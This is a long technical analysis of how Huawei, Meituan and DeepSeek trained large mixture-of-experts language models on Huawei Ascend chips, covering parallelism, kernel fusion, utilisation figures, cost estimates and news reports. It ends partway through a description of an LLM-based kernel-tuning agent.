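Unlike DeepSeek, which had to work with the H800's slowed NVLink, Huawei used tensor parallelism, mainly to save memory. It did this inside each server of eight chips, where the links between chips are fastest. It split each calculation into four parts so that chips could exchange the results of one part while computing the next. This cut the chips' waiting time to about a quarter of what it had been.

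Huawei kept each expert whole and distributed the 256 experts over all 32 chips in four servers, because splitting an expert with an inner width of 2,048 over eight chips would leave slices only 256 wide, too small for efficient matrix products. Its "4-way" expert parallelism therefore spreads the experts over 32 chips rather than four, which makes it closer to DeepSeek's arrangement.

Tokens still have to travel over slower links to reach experts in other servers. In an ordinary all-to-all, a chip sends a separate copy of a token to each of the token's eight experts, and most of those copies cross between servers. In Huawei's hierarchical version, each chip first sends every token once to its counterpart in each of the other three servers. The chips within each server then pass the tokens on to the right experts. By Huawei's count, this cuts traffic between servers from eight copies per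 token to three.

Some of those three copies are unnecessary because they go to servers that hold none of the token's experts. If the router chose at random, this would happen to about one copy in ten. But always sending all three keeps traffic between servers in a fixed pattern and removes the need for a limit like DeepSeek's four servers per token. DeepSeek's own software also sends one copy to a server and distributes it there, so the principle carried over without the code.

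DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for overlapping communication with computation, needs a second copy of the parameters. Huawei was short of memory, so it used its own schedule, which also pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another but builds on the two-piece pipeline. Huawei reports hiding 95% of the communication time behind computation.

Huawei used two further methods to free memory, one of which was selective recomputation. Training often saves memory by discarding all of a layer's intermediate results and recalculating them in the backward pass. Huawei did this only for results that take up a lot of memory but little time to recalculate: the keys and values of latent attention (which DeepSeek also recalculated), the copies of tokens sorted by expert, and the output of the activation function inside each expert.

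The other method, tensor swapping, is for results that would take too long to recalculate. The software copies them to the server's ordinary memory during the forward pass and fetches them back shortly before the backward pass uses them. The copying and much of the recalculation can happen while the chip is doing other work.

### From 18.9% to 30.0% utilisation

Huawei's first version reached an MFU of 18.9% and processed 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips. The final version reached 30.0% and 1.46 million tokens per second on about 6,000. Throughput per chip therefore rose by about 60%, and the larger cluster accounts for the rest of the increase. *Pangu Ultra MoE* lists four groups of changes, each added to the ones before it:

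| Change | MFU relative to the first version | Gain from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Selective recomputation and swapping | 1.158 | 16% |
| Overlap of communication and computation | 1.286 | 11% |
| Faster dispatch of work from the CPU | 1.492 | 16% |
| Fused kernels | 1.587 | 6% |

The order of the changes affects these numbers, since freeing memory first may have made the later ones possible. Still, a surprisingly large part of the gain came from reducing delays caused by the CPU, which has to start every kernel on the accelerator. Huawei tied processes to particular CPU cores, removed points at which chips waited for one another, and started long calculations early so that the CPU had time to prepare the next ones. Nvidia's engineers ran into the same bottleneck on GB200 chips, so it is not unique to the Ascend. The fused kernels are more specific to the Ascend. They combine several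 small operations into one, which reduces transfers between the cube cores, the vector cores and memory.

Huawei also raised MFU by a relative 10% with software that predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips during training to even out the work. The engineers tried a less demanding method, letting overloaded experts drop tokens, but this raised the loss on the 20-billion-parameter model, and the increase grew with the number of experts.

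Tokens per second are a safer basis for comparing the Ascend with the H800 than Huawei's reported utilization of 30.0% and V3's 38.9%, which make the chips look nearly equal. Huawei's throughput figures don't support so small a gap. At six operations per active parameter for each token, 1.46 million tokens per second on 6,000 chips come to 57 trillion useful operations per second on each chip. For that to be 30% of the chip's peak, the peak would have to be only 190 trillion, or about 215 trillion if attention adds as much work as it does in V3. *HyperParallel-FSDP* assumes a peak of 353 trillion for its Ascend runs. Huawei may have counted more operations per token or used a lower peak.

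### LongCat-2.0: a design for chips with little memory

LongCat-2.0 is much larger than Pangu. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, gives 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active per token, and more than 35 trillion tokens of training text. The usual estimate of the work is

6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

or about three times as much as V3 by the same rule. Meituan's launch post, as Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, quotes it, puts the cluster at "over 50K AI ASICs", meaning chips made for AI alone. Nugraha also points out that the post never calls them Chinese. Meituan did so elsewhere, in a statement about "domestic computing clusters" that appears in The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*.

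Meituan has not named the chips' maker, but it is probably Huawei. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reports that Meituan used Huawei's communication library, HCCL, to make training more stable. Which Huawei chip it used is less certain. According to the launch post, each device has much less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. Cunningham infers that the chip was the 910B or something similar, with 64 gigabytes, and rules out the 910C, which has 128.

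That conclusion may be premature, because a 910C consists of two dies, and a developer who counts each die as a device would also get 64 gigabytes per device. Meituan grouped its chips into "superpods" of up to 48 machines. With eight chips per machine, that makes 384 chips, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. So it is unclear what each of the 50,000 "ASICs" is.

Whichever chip Meituan used, memory was the main bottleneck. By Nugraha's count, the released weights take up 3.55 terabytes in BF16, so a single copy fills 56 devices with 64 gigabytes each, before counting gradients, the optimiser's data or intermediate results. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of the launch post, lists several remedies that resemble Huawei's, including selective recomputation and moving data to other memory when a chip is about to run out. Meituan also divided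 the optimiser's data among chips instead of storing many copies.

Other parts of the design reduce the work or the traffic per token:

- Some of the experts do nothing and return the token unchanged. When the router picks them, the token needs less arithmetic, so the number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion. Meituan introduced these "zero-computation experts" in an earlier model, which it describes in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025).
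- A shortcut around the experts, from the same earlier model, lets chips continue with other calculations while tokens travel to their experts and back. It has the same purpose as DualPipe, but Meituan built it into the model.
- A table with 135 billion parameters stores vectors for short sequences of tokens. Looking up a vector takes almost no arithmetic. The table itself takes a lot of memory, however, so Meituan had to write an extra form of parallelism to divide it among chips.
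- Sparse attention compares each token with a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. Meituan started from DeepSeek's method and changed the selection so that the chip reads memory in longer continuous stretches. It also reuses one selection for two neighbouring layers. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes tests of the method on two smaller LongCat models.

Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier saved state during pre-training. Chips fail constantly in a cluster of this size, so this would be a considerable achievement. According to Cunningham, the safeguards included operations that give exactly the same result when repeated, which makes faulty hardware easier to spot, and checks for single flipped bits in memory.

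The resulting model is good but not among the best of its time. In Meituan's own tests, it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham reports that it scored close to smaller models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in outside tests.

### How efficient was LongCat's training?

Meituan has not published the exact duration of the run, the MFU or the failure rate. It has given improvements, but not the starting points needed to work out the final values. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report of the launch, reports that the daily failure rate fell by more than 70% and MFU rose by a factor of 1.5. The launch post claims 35% more throughput than a naive version. For the same model on the same chips, MFU and throughput rise by the same factor, so the MFU and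 throughput figures must refer to different starting points.

Cunningham's estimate assumes an MFU of 30%, Huawei's figure for Pangu, and that 40% to 75% of the time went into useful training. This gives about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. The estimate is a reasonable way to check whether Meituan's account is possible, but it adds no evidence that Chinese clusters reach 30% on very large runs, because it takes that figure from Pangu.

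One piece of evidence that doesn't depend on Pangu is 杨's report of a steady rate of more than one trillion tokens a day. At that rate, 35 trillion tokens take about 35 days, in line with the "more than a month" in Tabbit's summary. Each of the 50,000 chips would have done about 67 trillion useful operations per second out of a peak of 353 trillion, an MFU of 19%, not counting attention. Cunningham's 30% gives nearly the same duration only because the estimate also assumes a lot of lost time. The rate comes from Meituan, so it is independent of Huawei's figures, but Meituan has an interest in looking efficient.

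### How much of DeepSeek's method carried over

Pangu shows that DeepSeek's model design works on other chips, which is the weakest meaning of "generalises". Its dimensions are close to V3's, and in Huawei's comparison it did about as well as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, scoring 81.3 against 79.8 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 64.3 against 65.9 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. LongCat-2.0 differs more from V3, but it keeps the mixture of experts. It also keeps latent attention, according to pipenetwork's *LongCat-2.0-2bit*, a compressed copy of the model.

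Only the higher-level code carried over. Huawei trained Pangu with Nvidia's free Megatron framework and its own add-on, MindSpeed, but its engineers wrote new lower-level code, including kernels, an all-to-all and a schedule. Meituan also wrote its own versions of important operations, and said in its launch post that the software community around its chips is "still less developed" than Nvidia's. The ideas in DeepSeek's reports probably saved both companies some time, but neither could run DeepSeek's kernels as they were.

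Neither company has shown that it matched DeepSeek's cost. The table uses six operations per active parameter for all three models, so its figure for V3 is lower than the 385 trillion that includes attention.

| Model | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Useful operations per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 1,540 | 342 trillion |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Ascend 910B | 243 | 57 trillion |
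| LongCat-2.0 | Over 50,000, type not named | About 230 | 67 trillion |

Training on DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens at Pangu's speed would take 6,000 Ascend chips 117 days, or 16.9 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.66 million H800-hours DeepSeek used. An Ascend 910B would have to rent for about 32 cents an hour to match DeepSeek's pre-training cost of $5.3 million, which assumes $2 an hour for an H800. The same calculation gives about 30 cents for the chips that trained LongCat-2.0, or 39 cents after adjusting for LongCat's larger number of active parameters.

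## DeepSeek's own move towards Huawei chips, from R2 to V5

Huawei and Meituan each trained a large model on Chinese chips with code they had written for those chips. DeepSeek started with a lot of code for Nvidia hardware, so its attempts to switch are a more direct test of how much its savings depend on that code. DeepSeek has documented only a small part of this work. Most other information about it comes from news reports with unnamed sources and from a leaked transcript.

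### R2, the run that reportedly failed

DeepSeek's models were running on Huawei chips by the end of January 2025. *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, cites a book by Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University that describes how DeepSeek and Huawei installed and tested more than 3,000 Ascend chips for V3 and R1 over the Lunar New Year holiday. The chips were used for inference, which means running a finished model. Inference needs only the forward pass, and an operator can run many separate copies of the model, so a fault in one copy doesn't stop the others.

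Training went much worse, according to an August 2025 Financial Times report that DeepSeek has never confirmed. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips after R1, and DeepSeek tried to train its successor, R2, on them. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, says DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* lists three causes from the same report: unstable performance, slow links between chips, and the limits of CANN, Huawei's software platform. DeepSeek then reportedly went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's Ascend chips for inference.

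All three problems would badly hurt a model like V3. Its all-to-all traffic took about as long as its calculations even on the H800, so slower links would leave the arithmetic units idle. DeepSeek's own engineers would have to write any kernels missing from CANN and replace the slow ones. Instability is worse still, because the chips in a training run depend on one another's results at every step, and one faulty chip can hold up thousands. Tom's Hardware suggests that DeepSeek may have started working with CANN only that spring and run out of time. It also notes that nobody has said which Huawei system DeepSeek used, so the slow links may have belonged to an older one.

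An earlier report gave different reasons for R2's delay. In June 2025 the US outlet The Information blamed a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips and wrote that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the model's performance (summarised in TechNode, 2025). Both accounts could be true, so Huawei's chips may explain only part of the delay.

DeepSeek kept pursuing Chinese hardware. A week after the Financial Times report, it released V3.1, which used an FP8 number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips (Goldman, 2025, *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*). The Ascend 910C has no native FP8 arithmetic, so DeepSeek was presumably preparing for the 910C's successor.

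### V4: one kernel for two makes of chip

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. In the months before, it had worked with Huawei and a second Chinese chip designer to rewrite parts of the model's code, according to a story by The Information cited in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026). DeepSeek also gave Huawei early access to the model and withheld it from US chipmakers, although it had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers.

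The best-documented result of this work is the kernel for V4's MoE layers, which DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. *DeepSeek-V4* divides each layer's work into four main stages: the chips send tokens to their experts, the experts do one round of matrix multiplication, they do a second round, and the chips send the results back. If these stages run one after another, the arithmetic units are idle during the first and last stages, and the network is idle during the two in the middle.

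DeepSeek's kernel splits the experts into small groups called waves. The chip starts calculating as soon as all the tokens for the first wave have arrived, while the tokens for the second wave are travelling. Once the pipeline is full, the chip calculates for one wave, receives tokens for the next and sends back the results of finished experts, all at the same time. An earlier method, Comet, overlapped the stages only in pairs, sending tokens during the first round of multiplication and returning results during the second.

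Compared with strong versions that used separate kernels, this made inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast. The gain rose to as much as 1.96 in jobs where speed of response matters most, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. A simple calculation shows why these numbers stay below two. If a layer's communication would otherwise run separately and the kernel hides all of it, then

speedup = (computing time + communication time) ÷ computing time

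Communication in V4's MoE layers takes less time than computation, so the new kernel's speedup can't exceed two unless it also speeds up something else. A speedup of 1.50 to 1.73 would mean that communication takes 50% to 73% as long as computation.

The kernel shows that the schedule isn't specific to Nvidia chips. It is weaker evidence about speed on the Ascend, because DeepSeek gives only one range for both makes of chip. The measurements also cover inference, not pre-training. In April DeepSeek published only the CUDA version, so engineers elsewhere could not reuse the Ascend code until at least 30 September, when DeepSeek released Ascend support for several of its libraries.

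V4's wider experts also make slow links less of a problem, because they do 6,144 operations per byte of traffic, against 4,096 in V3. Communication can fully overlap with computation if a chip's peak arithmetic rate, divided by its link bandwidth, is no more than the experts' operations per byte. *HyperParallel-FSDP* assumes that an Ascend chip peaks at 353 trillion operations per second. Such a chip would need about 57 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth for V4's experts, against 86 for V3's, if it also sends tokens out in eight bits. DeepSeek does not say that it widened the experts to suit Huawei's chips, and the change helps on Nvidia chips too.

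### Which chips trained V4?

Two months before the release, an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwell chips, which US rules bar it from buying, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official also predicted that DeepSeek would publicly credit Huawei's chips, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. The claim about Blackwell chips comes from this one official, and there is no public account of how the official knew.

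On the day of the release, Huawei said that its chips had been used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two versions. Baptista, who reported this for Reuters, added that DeepSeek had not said whether it trained V4 on Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek itself had said it trained the model on Ascend processors, but Fortune may have attributed Huawei's statement to DeepSeek. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei's engineers, in a livestream about the model, said their work adapting it was for inference.

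Even on the most generous reading, Huawei's statement covers a small part of the work. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter and token, pre-training took:

- V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations
- V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

If Ascend chips had done all of Flash's pre-training, that would be about a fifth of the total for the two models.

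DeepSeek's own paper indicates that at least some of V4's training code was for Nvidia chips. To make training runs exactly repeatable, DeepSeek gave each streaming multiprocessor, a unit of Nvidia's chips, its own memory for adding up gradients in the backward pass of attention. A backward pass happens only in training. The paper also describes the training framework as an extension of the one DeepSeek built for V3. This evidence doesn't settle where every stage ran, since DeepSeek could have kept a second version of the code for the Ascend, as it did with the MoE kernel.

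The most likely role for Huawei's chips is in post-training. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning, and then trained one model to imitate them all. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, other software scores them, and the chips then adjust the model's parameters. As Cunningham explains, most of the computing time goes into generating the answers, which is inference and can run on independent copies of the model. DeepSeek could have used Ascend chips to generate answers and Nvidia chips to update the parameters. A group in Shenzhen has since used Ascend 910C chips for post-training that updated all of V4-Pro's parameters. Huawei's hardware can therefore handle at least some work of this kind, though this doesn't establish whether DeepSeek used it that way.

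### The leaked investor session

More details came from a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the meeting to May 2026 and the leak to 23 July. According to a note at the top of the Chinese text, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Two days after the leak, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek had suspended a funding round. Their report makes an outright forgery unlikely, but some of the transcript's figures may still be wrong.

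At least one detail in the minutes is doubtful. They describe TileLang, a programming language for writing kernels, as DeepSeek's own, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, but the V4 paper credits it to other researchers and describes DeepSeek as a user that works closely with the project. The minutes also put the performance loss from using TileLang to reduce dependence on CUDA at only 1% to 2%, a figure that is hard to rely on without a published test.

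The most important figure for training is Huawei's allocation of about 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that larger internet companies received more, and that Liang said they needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". Liang also said DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek had access to restricted Nvidia chips, which fits the US official's claim but doesn't confirm that Blackwells trained V4. DeepSeek's purchases would also be poor evidence that training on Huawei chips is cheap, because cost wasn't the main motive.

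The 16,000 chips probably came too late to do much for V4. At the April release, DeepSeek expected large systems built from Ascend 950s to reach the market in volume only in the second half of the year, and said V4-Pro's price could then fall sharply. Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash, and DeepSeek blamed a shortage of high-end computing power. So it needed Huawei's chips most immediately to serve customers. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 of them could handle DeepSeek's current inference load and much of its post-training.

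### The plan for V5

On 3 November 2026 the Chinese news agency Cailian Press reported, in a story carried by 东方财富网, that DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. It cited several unnamed people in the industry. Another Chinese outlet, Caiwen, made the more specific claim that V5 will use the Ascend 950 and arrive in 2027. 金融界 relayed that claim in a short AI-written item, *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026), and Li (2026) reported the same plan a day later in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

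The reports disagree about how DeepSeek used Ascend chips in the past. According to 金融界, the chips were used only to run the previous generation, not to train it, which contradicts what Huawei said about V4-Flash. 东方财富网 makes a weaker claim, that DeepSeek had used them mainly for inference.

A training run the size of V4-Pro's looks feasible on 16,000 of the new chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, one version of the chip, would need about 49 days for a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 2.45 million chip-days. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 40% as many operations, so:

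0.4 × 2.45 million chip-days ÷ 16,000 chips ≈ 61 days

Cunningham's full range of assumptions about utilisation and lost time gives an estimate of six weeks to six months. The final run may also account for only a fifth or less of the computing a new model requires, including experiments and post-training. At that rate, the whole programme would keep 16,000 chips busy for most of a year, with none left to serve customers. DeepSeek would need more Huawei chips, or Nvidia chips for the rest of the work. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make.

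DeepSeek may also be shaping the hardware it will train on. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, reports that it is working with Huawei on the design of future chips. The V4 paper suggests what DeepSeek might ask for. DeepSeek's fused kernel uses arithmetic, memory and network heavily at the same time, so chips hit their power limit, and DeepSeek wants more power headroom. It also wants chips to notify one another faster when data is ready. Each chip currently has to fetch tokens from the others, because sending them in small pieces would require too many slow notifications.

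Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They already call the software mature. Cunningham is more cautious, noting that DeepSeek still appears to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important training runs.

### Tied to Nvidia, or too early for Huawei?

The repeated breakdowns in R2's training run suggest faults in the chips, the network or the basic software, rather than the loss of savings that depended on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek had built its software around CUDA, and the schedule and kernels that kept communication between chips from slowing V3's training assumed NVLink, InfiniBand and Nvidia's streaming multiprocessors. None of that would run on Huawei's Ascend chips. But losing these savings should make a run slower and more expensive, not prevent it from finishing. Without FP8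 and the cluster code, V3 would still have cost no more than about $11.5 million to train on H800s.

The other reading, that Huawei's platform wasn't ready in 2025, explains the reported instability better. But by May of that year Huawei had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with a design close to V3's, on about 6,000 older Ascend chips. The platform probably worked for Huawei's engineers because they had built it. They could write their own kernels and all-to-all software and knew where CANN was weak, while outsiders had to work with compilers and libraries whose source code Huawei opened only that August. A year later Meituan, an outside company, completed a much larger run on Chinese chips, probably Huawei's.

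The second reading is therefore more convincing, if the Financial Times report is right, but it still leaves Nvidia with an advantage. DeepSeek's engineers know their model better than anyone and had Huawei's help. Even so, if the reports about V5 are correct, about two years will have passed between their first attempt to train on Ascend chips and their first full pre-training run on them. DeepSeek could wait because it still had Nvidia chips to train on.

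## DeepSeek-V4 training moved to Huawei chips: a port measured step by step

DeepSeek has published very little about how fast its training code runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in southern China, gives more detail. It describes continued training of V4-Pro, DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on the Ascend 910C. With published open-source recipes, the chips reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 11.67%, and tuning raised this to 34.22%, or 2.93 times as much. Both figures are for the same model on the same type of chip, so their ratio is much more reliable than a comparison of MFU between vendors.

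The Shenzhen government made the project public in a social media post on 5 June 2026, six weeks after DeepSeek released V4. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that the cluster had at least 1,000 chips and that Huawei took part alongside three research institutions. So the port, like Pangu, had help from the chipmaker. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) treated the announcement as a claim, and the paper that followed in July supports it with measurements.

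The team trained V4 to be better at operations research, the mathematics of planning things like delivery routes and staff rosters, first on more text from the field and then on worked examples. V4-Pro's average score on four sets of such problems rose from 70.16% to 77.33%, and its scores on general tests of mathematics and programming held steady or improved. These results are also a good sign that the new kernels calculate correctly. Speed alone wouldn't show this, because a faulty kernel can run fast and still produce wrong gradients.

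### Where the time went

The team recorded the operations that the chips ran during a training step with the original way of dividing the work. Added together, they took about 78 seconds of device time:

| Activity | Seconds | Share of device time |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 37.3 | 47.8% |
| Exchanges for tensor and data parallelism | 19.7 | 25.2% |
| Transfers between pipeline stages | 15.0 | 19.2% |
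| All-to-all between experts | 5.9 | 7.6% |
| Other communication | 0.2 | 0.2% |

Communication accounted for 52.2% of the total. Much of the time recorded as "transfers between pipeline stages" was spent waiting, because a chip that is ready to receive data from the previous stage counts as communicating until the data arrives. Faster links would do little to shorten this wait, and reducing it requires a more even division of the work or a schedule with smaller gaps.

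The calculations also had problems. The next table lists some of the kernels that took the most time. The last column gives the share of running time in which the arithmetic units were busy. These are the matrix units for the two kinds of matrix multiplication and the vector units for the other kernels.

| Kernel | Share of compute time | Launches per step | Average time | Arithmetic units busy |
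|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, backward pass | 16.86% | 224 | 27.6 ms | 9.5% |
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | 12.77% | 5,600 | 0.84 ms | 52.5% |
| Matrix multiplication in the experts | 9.50% | 1,344 | 2.59 ms | 86.8% |
| Conversion between number formats | 6.02% | 40,063 | 0.055 ms | 5.7% |
| Attention indexer, backward pass | 5.52% | 96 | 21.1 ms | 5.5% |
| Addition | 5.40% | 16,579 | 0.12 ms | 14.0% |

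V4's sparse attention saves arithmetic by comparing each token only with the blocks of earlier text that an indexer selects. With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per generated token that DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 needed, according to Nvidia's page for the model. On the Ascend, however, gathering the scattered blocks and working out their addresses took far longer than the arithmetic. The backward kernel took longer than any other kernel, but the chip's matrix and vector units were each busy for only about a tenth of that time.

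By contrast, the experts' matrix multiplications kept the Ascend's matrix units busy 86.8% of the time, so the part of the model that makes a mixture of experts cheap moved to the chip without much trouble.

The third problem was the number of kernels. The chips ran 206,503 of them in a single step, not counting communication. PyTorch normally runs a model's code one operation at a time, so a short formula can become a long chain of kernels, each of which reads its input from memory and writes its output back. Kernels that finished in under 20 microseconds made up 58% of launches but only 2.2% of compute time. Somewhat longer kernels that mostly moved data took more of it. The conversions and additions in the table, for example, together took 11.4% of compute time. These figures leave out the gaps between kernels, when a chip waits for the CPU to start the next one.

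### Why the team rejected DeepSeek's schedule

DeepSeek's DualPipe hides the all-to-all between experts behind computation. The team considered its descendant, DualPipeV, and decided against it for two reasons.

Memory was one obstacle to using DualPipeV. Each Ascend device in the cluster had 64 gigabytes, and training already used 51.7 to 54.6 gigabytes at its peak. DualPipeV keeps two pieces of the model on every device, which the team expected would roughly double the memory needed for parameters and gradients. To make room, the team would have had to process smaller batches or discard and recalculate more intermediate results, and either would have reduced the gain.

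The other reason was that DualPipeV speeds up something that was already fast. The all-to-all accounted for only 14.5% of communication time and 7.6% of all device time. If the 78 seconds had all passed one after another, hiding the whole all-to-all would have made the step at most

1 ÷ (1 − 0.076) ≈ 1.08 times as fast

By contrast, V3's all-to-all communication took 30% to 50% of the step time without overlap in Nvidia's tests on H100s. By the same formula, hiding all of it could make training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. DeepSeek also had spare memory on its H800s.

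Some of this difference comes from the network. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system links 384 chips with fast connections, so tokens don't have to cross a much slower network to reach another server, as they did in DeepSeek's cluster. The rest comes from the model, because V4's experts do more arithmetic per byte of traffic than V3's. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), a blog post on V4's engineering, derives the ratio. If h is the length of a token's vector and d the inner width of an expert, sending one token to one expert takes 6hd operations and 3h bytes of traffic, and so

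6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

This assumes that tokens travel out in 8 bits and come back in 16. On a chip that sends 16 bits both ways, the traffic is 4h bytes and the ratio falls to 4,608, which is still above V3's 4,096. Comparing V3 on the H800 with V4 on the 910C therefore overstates the difference between the chips.

The team's decision was sensible for the job as it stood, but the team inferred DualPipeV's drawbacks from a profile of the job without a trial run, and both arguments have a weak point. DualPipeV doubles the space for parameters only if each of its two pieces is as large as the single piece they replace. Two half-sized pieces would take no extra space. The all-to-all also matters more once everything else is faster. If it still took 5.9 seconds after tuning had cut the total from 78 seconds to about 27, its share would rise from 7.6% to 22%. The team plans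 to look at pipeline schedules again.

For now, it chose virtual pipeline parallelism, the method Huawei used for Pangu, to shorten the gaps between the eight pipeline stages. Those gaps were taking up much more time than the all-to-all communication.

### Dividing the model differently

The largest item in the communication table came from tensor and data parallelism. The straightforward way to fit V4-Pro into 64 gigabytes per device was to split matrices four ways throughout the model, which required devices to exchange data frequently inside every layer.

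Different parts of a layer used different settings, a technique called parallel folding. The team split attention only two ways, which meant fewer exchanges and larger matrices, and kept each expert whole. V4-Pro's experts have an inner width of 3,072, so a four-way split would have left slices only 768 wide, too narrow to use the matrix units well. Huawei had kept Pangu's experts whole for the same reason. Parallel folding comes from Megatron, Nvidia's training framework, but it helped here on a competitor's chip.

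Splitting the model less takes more memory on each device, and the team found much of it in the optimiser, the part of the training software that updates the parameters. For each parameter it keeps a 32-bit master copy and two running averages of the gradients, 12 bytes in all:

1.6 trillion parameters × 12 bytes = 19.2 terabytes

This alone would fill the memory of 300 devices. The chips need the data only at the end of each step, when they update the parameters, so the software can keep it in the servers' ordinary memory until then. A simple version of this method makes the chips wait while the data is copied. To reduce the wait, the team divided the data into chunks, so that a chip updates one chunk while the next is copied in and the previous one is copied back. The freed memory allowed larger batches and less recalculation.

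Another change reduced the chips' idle time before the all-to-all. A chip can't send its tokens until the router has finished and the number going to each expert is known, so the chips had to wait. V4's shared expert doesn't depend on the router, so the team moved that expert's calculation into the wait. Developers of other models with a shared expert could do the same on any chip.

Given the 64 gigabytes, the Shenzhen team must have counted each of the 910C's two dies as a device. That makes it more plausible that Meituan did the same and trained LongCat-2.0 on 910Cs.

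### Fewer and larger kernels

To reduce the number of kernels, the team replaced whole chains of them with single kernels that keep intermediate results in the chip's fast local memory. It did this for three parts of the model:

| Part of the model | What it does | Time per step before | Time per step after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-connections | Carry four parallel streams of data between layers and mix them | 4.91 s | 2.07 s | 2.4 |
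| Activation function | Lets one half of an expert's intermediate result control the other half | 2.29 s | 0.41 s | 5.5 |
| Rotary embedding | Encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers | 3.02 s | 1.06 s | 2.8 |

The activation function is the clearest example. V4 limits the size of the function's inputs before multiplying the two halves. The original code used six kernels for the forward pass, some of which only wrote the limits to memory or rejoined the halves, and 13 for the backward pass. The team replaced them with one kernel for each pass. The mathematics is the same, but the forward pass takes 186 microseconds instead of 1,652.

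In the hyper-connections, much of the waste came from one instruction in the Python code that converted the data from 16 to 32 bits at the start. Every later kernel then had to move twice as many bytes, when data movement already limited its speed. The new kernels read 16-bit numbers and convert them inside the chip, so the sensitive sums are still done in 32 bits. Conversions in this part of the model now take 14 milliseconds per step, down from 413. The new code also stores the rotary embedding's sine and cosine tables, which the old code rebuilt at every step.

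Some of the slow kernels were written in Triton, a language for writing kernels that can run on more than one make of chip. When the team rewrote four of them in AscendC, two that normalise the data became about 7.5 times as fast and the other two about twice as fast. One reason was that the Triton version of the normalisation split its work into 4,096 blocks, while the AscendC version used 48 and handled several rows at a time in each. Because the Triton kernels ran on the Ascend, the team could start training before writing the AscendC versions, but it still needed those versions for speed.

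### AuraKernel, an AI agent that tunes kernels

The big kernels, such as the backward pass of sparse attention, were already single kernels, so they needed a different approach. The team built AuraKernel, an agent based on a large language model, to improve them. It starts with a kernel that gives correct results and works in three stages.

It first chooses how to cut the data into tiles. An Ascend chip loads one tile while it multiplies another and writes out a third, so the slowest of these activities determines how long the kernel takes. A solver looks for the tile sizes p that make the slowest one as short as possible:

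minimise over p: max(loading time, multiplying time, writing time, time for addresses and control)

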